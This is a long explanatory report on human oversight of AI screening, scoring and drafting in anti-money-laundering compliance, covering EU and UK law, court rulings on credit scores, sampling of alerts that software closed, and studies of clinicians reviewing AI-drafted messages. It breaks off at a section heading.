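For some customers, the Regulation specifies how senior the person must be. Under Article 42, senior management must approve a new or continuing relationship with a politically exposed person, and any occasional transaction for one. The Regulation also requires senior management to approve new correspondent relationships, in which one bank provides services to a bank outside the EU.

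If Maria's brother were a government minister, her analyst could therefore recommend accepting her but could not give the final approval. If the manager and the analyst both relied on the same AI summary, the bank might have no independent judgment despite having two signatures.

### Alerts after the account opens

AMLA began a consultation on how firms should monitor their customers on 3 June 2026. The draft guidelines cover keeping customer information up to date and monitoring transactions and activities (AMLA, *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship*, 2026). The consultation has closed, and the law firm CMS expects the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026 (*AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, 2026).

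AMLA's draft guidelines allow manual, automated and mixed monitoring. Firms that use AI must be able to explain its role, functioning and outputs to supervisors. Having advanced technology does not by itself prove that monitoring works. A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* describes the expected safeguard as "effective human oversight, where appropriate". The phrase "where appropriate" leaves firms to judge where oversight is needed.

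The draft is more specific about closing alerts. According to CMS, software may close a case if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator. The invented bank could therefore keep closing alerts automatically, provided its software checks for both. But the same software would determine whether the condition is met, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of that analysis.

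The responses to the consultation conflict. In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms, asks AMLA to confirm that firms need not use AI and to clarify how much they must understand about a supplier's proprietary model. The draft guidelines do not require full technical interpretability, and the association proposes that firms should be able to explain and challenge the tool without seeing its source code or training data. That seems reasonable for an analyst, who needs to know what the tool misses more than how its code works.

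Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, objects that the draft never says human intervention must be meaningful. It also claims that people cannot properly assess an automated judgment of whether somebody is a criminal, because they tend to believe the computer, especially when its output matches their prejudices. It therefore wants AMLA to prohibit automated crime detection altogether. The foundation gives no experimental evidence that reviewers always fail, and a ban would also remove tools that direct investigators to real cases. AMLA could easily meet the first objection by repeating the word "meaningful" from Article 76 and saying which monitoring decisions it applies to.

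### Is AML monitoring high-risk under the AI Act?

FinTech Global's *AI can spot AML risk, but it can’t take the fall*, a trade article based on a vendor's post, says that standalone AML monitoring falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, and the text of the Act supports this. If AML monitoring were high-risk, the Act would require the human oversight that AMLA's draft leaves to the firm's judgment.

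Annex III does not name AML monitoring, so the remaining doubt is whether its law enforcement entry covers it. That entry includes profiling people while detecting crimes, but only for systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, or by EU bodies that support them. A bank monitors customers because the law requires it to, and has no police powers. Similarly, under Recital 59, the financial intelligence units that receive firms' reports are not using high-risk law enforcement systems when they analyse information as an administrative task under AML law. It would be odd to treat the banks that send those reports more strictly.

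The answer can change if a bank uses the same system for something else. If Maria's laundering score also helps decide whether she gets a loan, the bank is using it to assess her creditworthiness and should treat the system as high-risk.

Article 5 separately bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban's wording is not limited to the police. A bank is less likely to breach it if its alerts start from actual transactions and a person examines them than if its software labels someone a likely launderer because of age and nationality.

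### How one bank finds money mules

A money mule is someone whose bank account receives stolen money and passes it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system that their employer, the Singapore bank OCBC, uses to find such accounts. It works in four stages:

1. Software turns each customer's records into 280 numerical features, such as the ratio of money received to money sent, or activity in the past week compared with the past 180 days.
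2. A model called LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, estimates the probability that the customer is a mule. The team adjusts the scores so that 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance.
3. A method called SHAP calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and selects the ten with the most influence.
4. A language model turns those ten into a short explanation, with a list of red flags and the features that support them.

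The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, but the analysts can investigate only about 100. The bank sends them cases that score at least 0.8. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the older rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, which works out to about 269 confirmed cases a month, up from about 129.

That is a large improvement, but the 89% figure is based on the judgments of analysts who had seen the model's alerts and explanations. If an explanation persuaded an analyst to confirm an innocent customer as a mule, the mistake would have raised the system's measured success. Confirmed cases also go back into the training data, so such a mistake can train the model to repeat it. The paper does not report a comparison with analysts who judged the same cases without the explanations.

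It is also unclear how many mules the system misses. In tests on past data, it found about 82% of known mules, but those tests used only cases that somebody had already reviewed. The actual share could be lower, because there may be mules among the thousands of customers who scored below 0.8 and whom no analyst examined.

The explanations need checking too. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate three language models' explanations of 20 alerts. The model the bank chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating a feature's influence, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misinterpreting the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test did not measure how convincing an explanation might be when the customer was innocent.

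The bank leaves final decisions to trained analysts and does not treat the explanation as a sufficient reason to act against a customer. To decide well, an analyst would need to look beyond the red flags. Age influenced the scores more than any other feature, and older customers scored higher. Such features can lead to indirect discrimination, according to the paper. The system also uses data about customers' devices. An EU bank that copied it would have to check whether it had obtained that data under the due diligence chapter, as Article 76(5) requires.

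### Evidence for and against the customer

The explanations at OCBC follow a format built around red flags. That may suit triage, but an investigator also needs reasons to think the customer is innocent. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a system that presents both. It gathers transactions, customer records, earlier cases and the bank's policies, and gives each item an identifier. A language model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case. The model must cite an item for each important claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately.

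The system next tests its explanation by changing a fact. Suppose it recommends investigating Maria and cites a payment to a company in a high-risk country as the reason. The system removes that payment and runs the case again. If the recommendation stays the same and the explanation still cites the removed payment, the payment was probably not the real reason.

In tests on synthetic data, 98% of the system's citations were valid, but its score for whether the evidence supported the claims was lower, at 0.88. A citation can point to a real document that does not prove the claim, so an investigator should open the cited items. For escalation, the system had an F1 score of 0.62, which is far too low to let it settle cases alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with false alarms and missed cases. Because the tests used no real bank data, they do not show how much the system would help a working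 investigator.

Article 76 also requires a firm that processes data about criminal offences to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. AI summaries could easily blur these distinctions. If a summary says only that Maria is "linked to fraud", the investigator cannot tell whether a court convicted her of fraud or a newspaper mentioned her former landlord in connection with it.

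### Who decides to report a suspicion?

In the EU, Article 69 of the Regulation requires a firm to report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds or activities are connected with crime. The firm's compliance officer sends the report. Article 76(5) does not list reporting among the decisions that need meaningful human intervention, so the case for human sign-off rests on the compliance officer's role and the firm's duty to assess the suspicion. This basis is less explicit than the rule for accepting a customer.

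British law assigns the decision to report a suspicion of money laundering to an individual. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, employees of banks and other regulated firms pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, often called the money laundering reporting officer. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require this officer to consider each internal report alongside other relevant information and decide whether there is knowledge or suspicion, or reasonable grounds for either. If so, the officer must tell the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

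The nominated officer can use an AI summary to do this work, but cannot pass the legal responsibility to the software. If software closes an alert earlier in the process, before any employee sees it, it is possible that no one will form a suspicion to pass on, and the officer will have nothing to decide.

In the United States, the duty to report falls on the bank, and the reporting rule does not name an officer who must make each decision. The banking agencies' examination manual describes a final decision-maker, who may be an individual or a committee. A bank has 30 days to report after it first detects suspicious activity, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025, *Co-Investigator AI*). The manual says that an automated alert does not start this period by itself, since the bank needs time to review it. That position may be harder to defend when the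 software has produced a reasoned conclusion that the customer is laundering money and nobody reads it for two months.

#### Co-Investigator AI

Naik and colleagues also present a system that drafts the narrative part of US suspicious activity reports, which tells the authorities who did what, when, where and how. They cite an official estimate that the final stages of a report take between 25 and 315 minutes. When they gave language models just the case data and a request for a narrative, the results were good for simple cases. In complex cases, the models invented transactions and contacts, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

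Co-Investigator AI divides the work among specialised programs called agents. One layer hides sensitive personal data before it reaches an outside language model. Other components look for signs of particular crimes, such as fraud against elderly people, and estimate which crimes fit the case. A planning agent then starts the relevant checks, for example on payment speed, countries or customer messages. Another agent writes the narrative, and a validation agent compares its amounts, dates, places and names with the source data. The validation agent sends any discrepancies to the investigator, who edits and checks the draft before the bank files it.

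Six experienced investigators gave the drafts average ratings of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for efficiency. The paper converts these ratings to percentages, reporting that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of the time. Under this conversion, even the worst possible rating of 1 would appear as a 20% time saving. The ratings show that the investigators found the drafts moderately useful, but not how many minutes the system saved or whether investigators caught its mistakes.

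The design leaves the wording and final checks to a person, but a finished draft can influence the decision to report because it describes the customer's behaviour as suspicious, possibly before the investigator has concluded that it is. The investigator may also correct names and dates in the draft without deciding whether the bank should send it. A bank could therefore use two sign-offs, one for the decision that the activity is suspicious and another for the accuracy of the narrative.

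### Keeping or closing the account

Closing a customer's account for AML reasons is a refusal to maintain the relationship, so Article 76(5) requires a person to be involved. The wording also covers decisions to maintain a relationship. Banks must review customers' information at least every year for high-risk customers and every five years for others. If a review ends with a decision to keep the customer, a person may have to be involved in that too. A bank could argue that when a review finds no problem, the account continues without anyone taking a decision. The text does not settle the point, and the answer will affect far more customers than closures do.

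Many account closures start with missing information. If a bank cannot complete its due diligence, Article 21 requires it to end the relationship, but AMLA's draft guidelines would let it suspend or restrict transactions first. The Electronic Money Association complains that the draft sets no limit on how long a "temporary" suspension may last. A frozen account can harm the customer as much as a closed one, so a person should approve a long suspension even if the account has not yet been closed.

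Monitoring software may not distinguish a customer who refuses to send a document from one who cannot get it. Privacy First wants AMLA to let banks close an account only when the customer could provide the information but refuses. It also wants banks to allow enough time, explain why they need the document, and telephone if the reply is unsatisfactory. The proposal on closure may go too far, since a bank cannot always keep a customer whose identity it cannot verify. But a telephone call is a practical way for the analyst to learn facts that are not in the file, for example that Maria's supplier has gone out of business and can no longer confirm her invoices.

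## When does AI screening become the decision itself?

A bank can have a person sign every decision that AML law reserves for people and still leave many outcomes to software. The person decides only the cases she receives, usually in the order the software sets, and often with a score attached. A pre-checking task can therefore settle the outcome in three ways:

- the AI closes a case, so nobody looks at it;
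- the AI ranks a case so low that nobody reaches it in time;
- a person decides the case but follows the AI's score almost every time.

European courts have mainly examined reliance on scores, in disputes about credit.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

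The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself was an automated decision. In case C-634/21, the CJEU (2023) answered that it can be. It examined the three conditions of Article 22, which require a decision that is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect.

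The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The Court held that a score significantly affects an applicant like OQ if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Refusing almost every low scorer is clearly enough, but a bank that refuses 60% of them can't tell from the judgment whether it meets the test. The finding also concerned only low scores, so a bank may meet the test even if its staff examine high scorers carefully.

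The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank couldn't explain it either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

#### What this means for firms that buy scores

How a firm uses the scores it buys can change the supplier's legal position. Suppose Maria applies to a bank for a loan in her own name. The score is one piece of evidence among several if the bank's analyst weighs it against her accounts and sometimes accepts applicants with low scores. But if the bank refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, the supplier has taken an automated decision about each of them and needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

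The bank still has its own duties. The CJEU did not settle whether the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, but under the European regulators' 2018 guidelines it would be if staff routinely applied the score. The consultancy PwC advises firms that rely on bought scores to comply with Article 22 themselves and to tell consumers how the scores influence credit decisions. To do this, a bank needs a contract that requires the supplier to explain its scores.

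The judgment concerned credit, but its three conditions can also apply outside lending. If a supplier rates Maria as a likely money launderer and the bank refuses nearly everyone with that rating, the supplier may have made the decision. An exception might be easier to find here, because the GDPR's recitals mention that a law may authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud and tax evasion. EU banks would still have to follow the AML rules on who accepts or refuses a customer.

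### How later rulings apply and limit SCHUFA

Regulators and courts soon applied the judgment to individual consumers. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The Wiesbaden court later heard the case of a consumer with a score of 85.96% whose loan application had failed. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA had violated the consumer's rights by not explaining which factors and weights produced the score.

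PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split among German courts over how much a consumer has to prove. A court in Leipzig held in 2024 that an abstract risk that the score would determine a decision was enough. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that it had determined the decision in the claimant's own case. OLG München (2025), a July ruling by Munich's higher regional court, took the stricter view of a claim to stop automated scoring. The court reasoned that Article 22 protects people from automated decisions, and that merely calculating a probability is not yet such a decision.

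Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires a concrete decision. A mail-order company had looked up a consumer's credit score in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let people with bad scores pay by invoice or instalments, and a lower court ruled that this possibility entitled the consumer to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June because the lower court had not established that the company made any decision about this consumer.

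#### The German presumption

Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires a concrete disadvantage, but it has made this much easier to prove. On 21 October 2026 it ruled on claims by four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the Federal Court set aside judgments in their favour because the Dresden court had not examined whether the scores had harmed them. The Dresden court must now do so.

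Claimants need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a firm and that a refusal soon followed. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*. SCHUFA can try to rebut this presumption, according to the consumer advice article *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*.

This presumption could cover most refusals that involve a score bought from a credit agency, because a bank normally requests the score while considering the application. To rebut it, SCHUFA would need evidence from the bank's files that the bank weighed other facts. Credit agencies therefore have a reason to ask banks for this evidence, but a bank whose analysts simply follow the score will have little to send.

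*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can demand a full explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. This objection may soon matter less for SCHUFA's scores because, according to Reuters, a German law that takes effect on 20 November 2026 will require SCHUFA to explain its methods even without a refusal.

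### Alerts that nobody sees

The SCHUFA rulings help people whom a score has harmed. But if the AI wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer, the launderer won't go to court over it, so the bank has to look for the mistake itself.

Suppose the AI in the invented bank passes on 480 of the month's 500 suspicious alerts, and the other 20 are among the 7,000 alerts it closed. About 99.7% of its closures are then correct, but the bank has lost 4% of its suspicious alerts before any reviewer starts work. Even perfect reviewers could find only 480, so giving them more time or better training would not recover the other 20.

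The bank doesn't know that 20 alerts were wrongly closed, but it can estimate the number by having investigators re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 would be encouraging, but with 20 wrong closures among the 7,000, a sample of that size contains none of them about 42% of the time.

#### The rule of three

How high could the error rate be if the sample is clean? Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a share *p* of the closures is wrong, a closure picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* closures are all right is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The bank wants the error rate at which a clean sample would be unlikely, and the usual standard for "unlikely" is 5%:

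(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 300 clean closures, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, *p*, is about 1%, or 70 of the 7,000. If the true error rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean. The table gives the result for other sample sizes, assuming 20 minutes per re-examination.

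| Clean closures in the sample | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong closures this allows | Chance of a clean sample if 20 are wrong | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 210 | 75% | 33 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 70 | 42% | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 21 | 5% | 333 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 | Under 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean closures. The rule is slightly too cautious when the sample is such a large part of the total, so about 2,400 would be enough for a single month. The bank could also examine 300 a month for ten months, as long as the AI, its settings and the launderers' methods stay much the same. If the bank installs a new model in month six, the first five months of samples are evidence only about the old one.

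If the investigators find one mistake in the sample of 300, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 110 wrong closures. The formula also works only if investigators recognise every mistake they examine. If they overlook half of them, the bound for a sample of 300 in which they find no mistakes doubles to 2%, or 140 wrong closures.

The bank must draw the sample from all its closures. Investigators may prefer alerts that scored just below the threshold, since they will probably find more mistakes there. But sampling only those alerts gives no estimate of the mistakes among alerts that scored close to zero, which might include a laundering method new to the AI. A bank can take both samples if it reports the results separately.

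OCBC's money mule system could miss many mules among the cases that analysts don't examine. If it scores 25,000 cases in a week and analysts examine 100, they don't see the other 24,900. If 0.1% of those were mules, the system would miss about 25 a week. At 1%, it would miss 249, almost three times as many as the analysts find. Both rates are invented, and the tests that Zhang and colleagues report can't establish the real one because they used cases that had already been reviewed.

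### Alerts that wait too long

An alert can also stay open without anybody reviewing it. Suppose the invented bank's reviewers can handle only 2,800 of the 3,000 alerts they receive each month, and they start with the highest scores. The 200 lowest-ranked alerts wait, and they wait again the next month because most of the 3,000 new alerts rank higher. After a year the backlog is 2,400 alerts. The bank's records show them as open, so the bank can truthfully say that software has not closed them.

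If one of these alerts concerns a launderer, the money may be gone before a reviewer opens the alert. Delay can hurt innocent customers too. If Maria's application waits six weeks behind cases the AI ranks as more urgent, her supplier may sell the furniture to somebody else before a reviewer approves the application.

A shortage of reviewers is easier to notice when a backlog grows than when the bank sets the threshold so that reviewers can always clear the queue, as OCBC does. Zhang and colleagues explain that a lower threshold would find more mules but produce more alerts than the analysts can handle.

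### The same threshold can produce very different queues

The effect of a fixed threshold depends on how the AI produces the score. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups that an organisation might reasonably choose. For example, some gave the model sample answers, and one asked it to reason step by step first. A rule then flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review.

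The set-ups were about equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. But the rule flagged between 0.9% of answers (about 11) and 41.0% (about 490), depending on the set-up.

Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers and picked them fairly well, since the answers it did not flag were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the model reasoned step by step, nearly every score was close to 1, even for answers that differed from the human coding. The rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the full set.

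Part of this difference may arise because, when the model reasons first, the software takes the score from a point before the final answer. But a bank could make the same mistake, and its reviewers might notice only that they had less work. With 10,000 alerts a month, a drop in the share flagged from 36% to 0.9% would cut the number sent to them from 3,600 to 90.

A bank might instead run the AI several times and send a person only the cases where the runs disagree. Yorke found a weakness in this approach too. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer, but the human coders had chosen a different one. No reviewer would have received any of those questions, though the model was not necessarily wrong, since some of them fit more than one topic.

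The study covers one model and one task, and no reviewers took part because the review was hypothetical. This makes it weak evidence of how much a bank's queue would change. Still, overall accuracy barely moved, which gives a bank good reason to measure the change in its queue before it alters a set-up.

### Staff who resisted faulty scores

People do not always follow a score, and a study from child protection gives some idea of when they don't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, often only slightly.

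The researchers compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Later outcomes supported their choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

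Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a highest-risk report, yet they investigated only 66% of these reports, and 57% of those the tool had marked as highest-risk by mistake. The tool clearly influenced staff, but they followed it far less often than German banks followed a low SCHUFA score, which they did in "almost all cases".

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records themselves, so they had the correct data even when the tool did not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether staff who start with the tool would do as well. The study looked back at real decisions and could not test these explanations separately. Staff were less successful with overstated scores, except in the highest range.

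The tool also never closed a report. Staff investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. If the county had let software close those reports, as the invented bank does with its alerts, nobody could have corrected the scores.

A bank that discovers a fault in its own scores can make the same comparison. It recalculates the scores, finds past cases where the displayed score was wrong, and checks whether its analysts decided those cases differently from cases where the same score was correct. If the analysts had the evidence and their decisions were no different, they were probably following the score.

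### Designing the screening step

A named person at the bank should approve the rule for closing alerts, including its threshold, because the threshold determines how many suspicious alerts the bank will miss in order to save work. OCBC's team chose a threshold of 0.8 because it had the best F1 score in its tests. F1 treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, which is a value judgment that a compliance manager may well disagree with.

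The manager who sets the threshold needs figures to choose it. Suppose tests suggest that passing 4,000 alerts to reviewers instead of 3,000 would reduce the number of missed suspicious cases from 20 to 9. At ten minutes each, the extra 1,000 alerts would take 167 hours to review and uncover 11 suspicious cases, or about 15 hours per case. She may or may not consider this worthwhile, but she can give a reason for her decision, which she couldn't do if a supplier had preset the threshold.

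Her approval should cover everything that changes the queue: the model version, its instructions, the way the software reads the score, and the threshold. Before changing any of these, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same past alerts and count how many each would close. The bank should also investigate if the share of alerts that reach reviewers suddenly falls, even if nobody there has changed anything, because a supplier may have updated its model.

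A manager who approves the rule has not decided the 7,000 closures. The ICO likewise does not count designing a system as human involvement. If the law requires a person to decide a case, the AI must pass it to a person, whatever score it gives the case.

The manager should also receive the results of the random samples and decide in advance how many mistakes would stop automatic closing. When investigators find an alert that was wrongly closed, they should reopen it and search for others like it. If the AI closed one alert because it misread payments through a certain app, it has probably closed more for the same reason.

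The bank can test the order of the queue by picking 100 of the 3,000 passed alerts at random each month and having reviewers examine them promptly, whatever their rank. About 16 of the 100 should be suspicious, since 480 of the 3,000 are. The order is useful if nearly all of these come from the top half of the ranking, and no better than chance if around eight come from the bottom half. One month's numbers are small enough to mislead, so the bank should combine several months before it changes the ranking. In the meantime, it can set a maximum waiting time after which an alert moves to the front, so that a low score delays a review but never prevents it.

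## How should AI-written drafts be checked before customers see them?

Once an analyst has decided an application, the bank has to tell the customer, and it may have AI write the first version of the letter. Suppose the analyst refuses Maria because she has not shown where her money came from. The refusal is justified, and the AI drafts this explanation:

> We asked for proof of the source of your funds on 10 March and did not receive a reply. We therefore cannot open an account for you. You are welcome to apply again after six months.

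The draft reads well, but Maria did reply, with a bank statement that covered two of the twelve months the bank had asked about. The bank also has no six-month rule, and the draft doesn't tell her how to complain. If the letter goes out, she will think her reply got lost and may wait half a year for no reason.

The analyst read the documents before reaching a conclusion, but the person who checks the letter starts with a finished draft and has to trace its claims back to the documents. She can find the first two mistakes by comparing each claim with the file and the bank's policy. Nothing in the draft points to the missing complaint procedure, so to notice it she needs to know what the letter should contain before she reads it.

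Most of the evidence on how well people check AI-written drafts comes from health care, where AI drafts replies to patients' messages and notes of their appointments.

### Doctors who checked faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

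- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

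Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing it. A bank therefore can't treat an edited letter as proof that somebody checked it, because the reviewer may have softened the greeting without opening the file.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. These ratings are more reasonable than they sound, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. But a doctor who trusts the drafts in general still has to find the ones that could harm a patient. Many doctors missed them, and the researchers name automation bias as one possible reason.

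The study was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies. Every message also came with a draft, so the study can't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. Some trials of AI-assisted diagnosis can, because they include doctors working without AI. Still, the results should concern a bank. If 50 of its letters each month contained a serious error and its reviewers missed errors at the same rate as these doctors, about 33 would reach customers.

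### Staff ignore most drafts

Reviewers in real clinics can also discard the draft and write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used computer logs to follow 75 staff at a large New York health system for ten months. Staff started from the AI's draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. The share rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the AI.

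Replies took a median of 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 seconds without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. That saves 24 seconds on each of the roughly 19 in every 100 drafts that staff used, or nearly eight minutes per 100 drafts. Spending six seconds looking at each of the other 81 would cancel the saving. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that staff never answered. The comparison wasn't randomised, and staff may have used drafts mainly for easy messages, so the true saving could be smaller.

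Use was higher in a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians started from the AI draft for 58% of 919 replies, but they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those. The AI therefore contributed a noticeable part of about one reply in four.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies and reports mixed results on time. In one study, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying, and wrote longer replies. In another, staff saved no time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports low use and inconsistent time savings. A bank should therefore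 measure time across the whole process, including drafts its staff throw away, before it counts on any savings.

Most of these systems used GPT-4 or older models. In one early simulation that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of the drafts for cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models probably write better drafts, so that rate may well have fallen. But if errors become rarer, reviewers get less practice at finding them.

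### What reviewers overlook

Clinicians filter out many bad drafts when they choose which ones to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a language model look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system. The model found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used, and 0.69 among the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians mostly avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer or another patient's data.

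Subtle omissions, such as not telling the patient to seek urgent care or what to do if symptoms got worse, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts. This fits the idea that people notice wrong statements more easily than missing ones, but the evidence is thin. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and one or two of them could account for the increases, which were about one percentage point or less. In addition, a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed exactly with a physician on only half of 100 test messages.

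A reviewer has to check an AI-written draft for both omissions and invented content. In *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that omissions can be harder to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. They cite research in which 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something relevant that the notes left out. However, 44% of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

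In Biro's study, though, doctors missed the errors that were visible in the drafts (the misspelled medicine and the outdated advice) about as often as they missed the overlooked emergencies.

#### Questions the AI doesn't ask

A draft can also lead a reviewer towards the wrong kind of reply. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. Three small models without special training or instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and offered a medical assessment in 89%.

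Dartmouth's article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could correct every detail of the diet advice without thinking of that question.

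Similarly, if a bank's AI drafts a refusal because Maria's supplier hasn't confirmed her invoices, the reviewer may check the dates and amounts in the letter without asking whether the supplier still exists. When the researchers trained the models on what clinicians want a reply to cover, the share of drafts with symptom questions rose to 29%, so training can partly fix this weakness.

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing the drafts would save. Another language model searched each draft for the content of the clinician's reply, then counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. By this measure, the best models reduced editing by 25% to 26%, while a reply by another clinician would have reduced it by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the AI. The researchers didn't time anyone, so editing might still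 take longer than writing from scratch, as the university warned.

### Why an older study looks more encouraging

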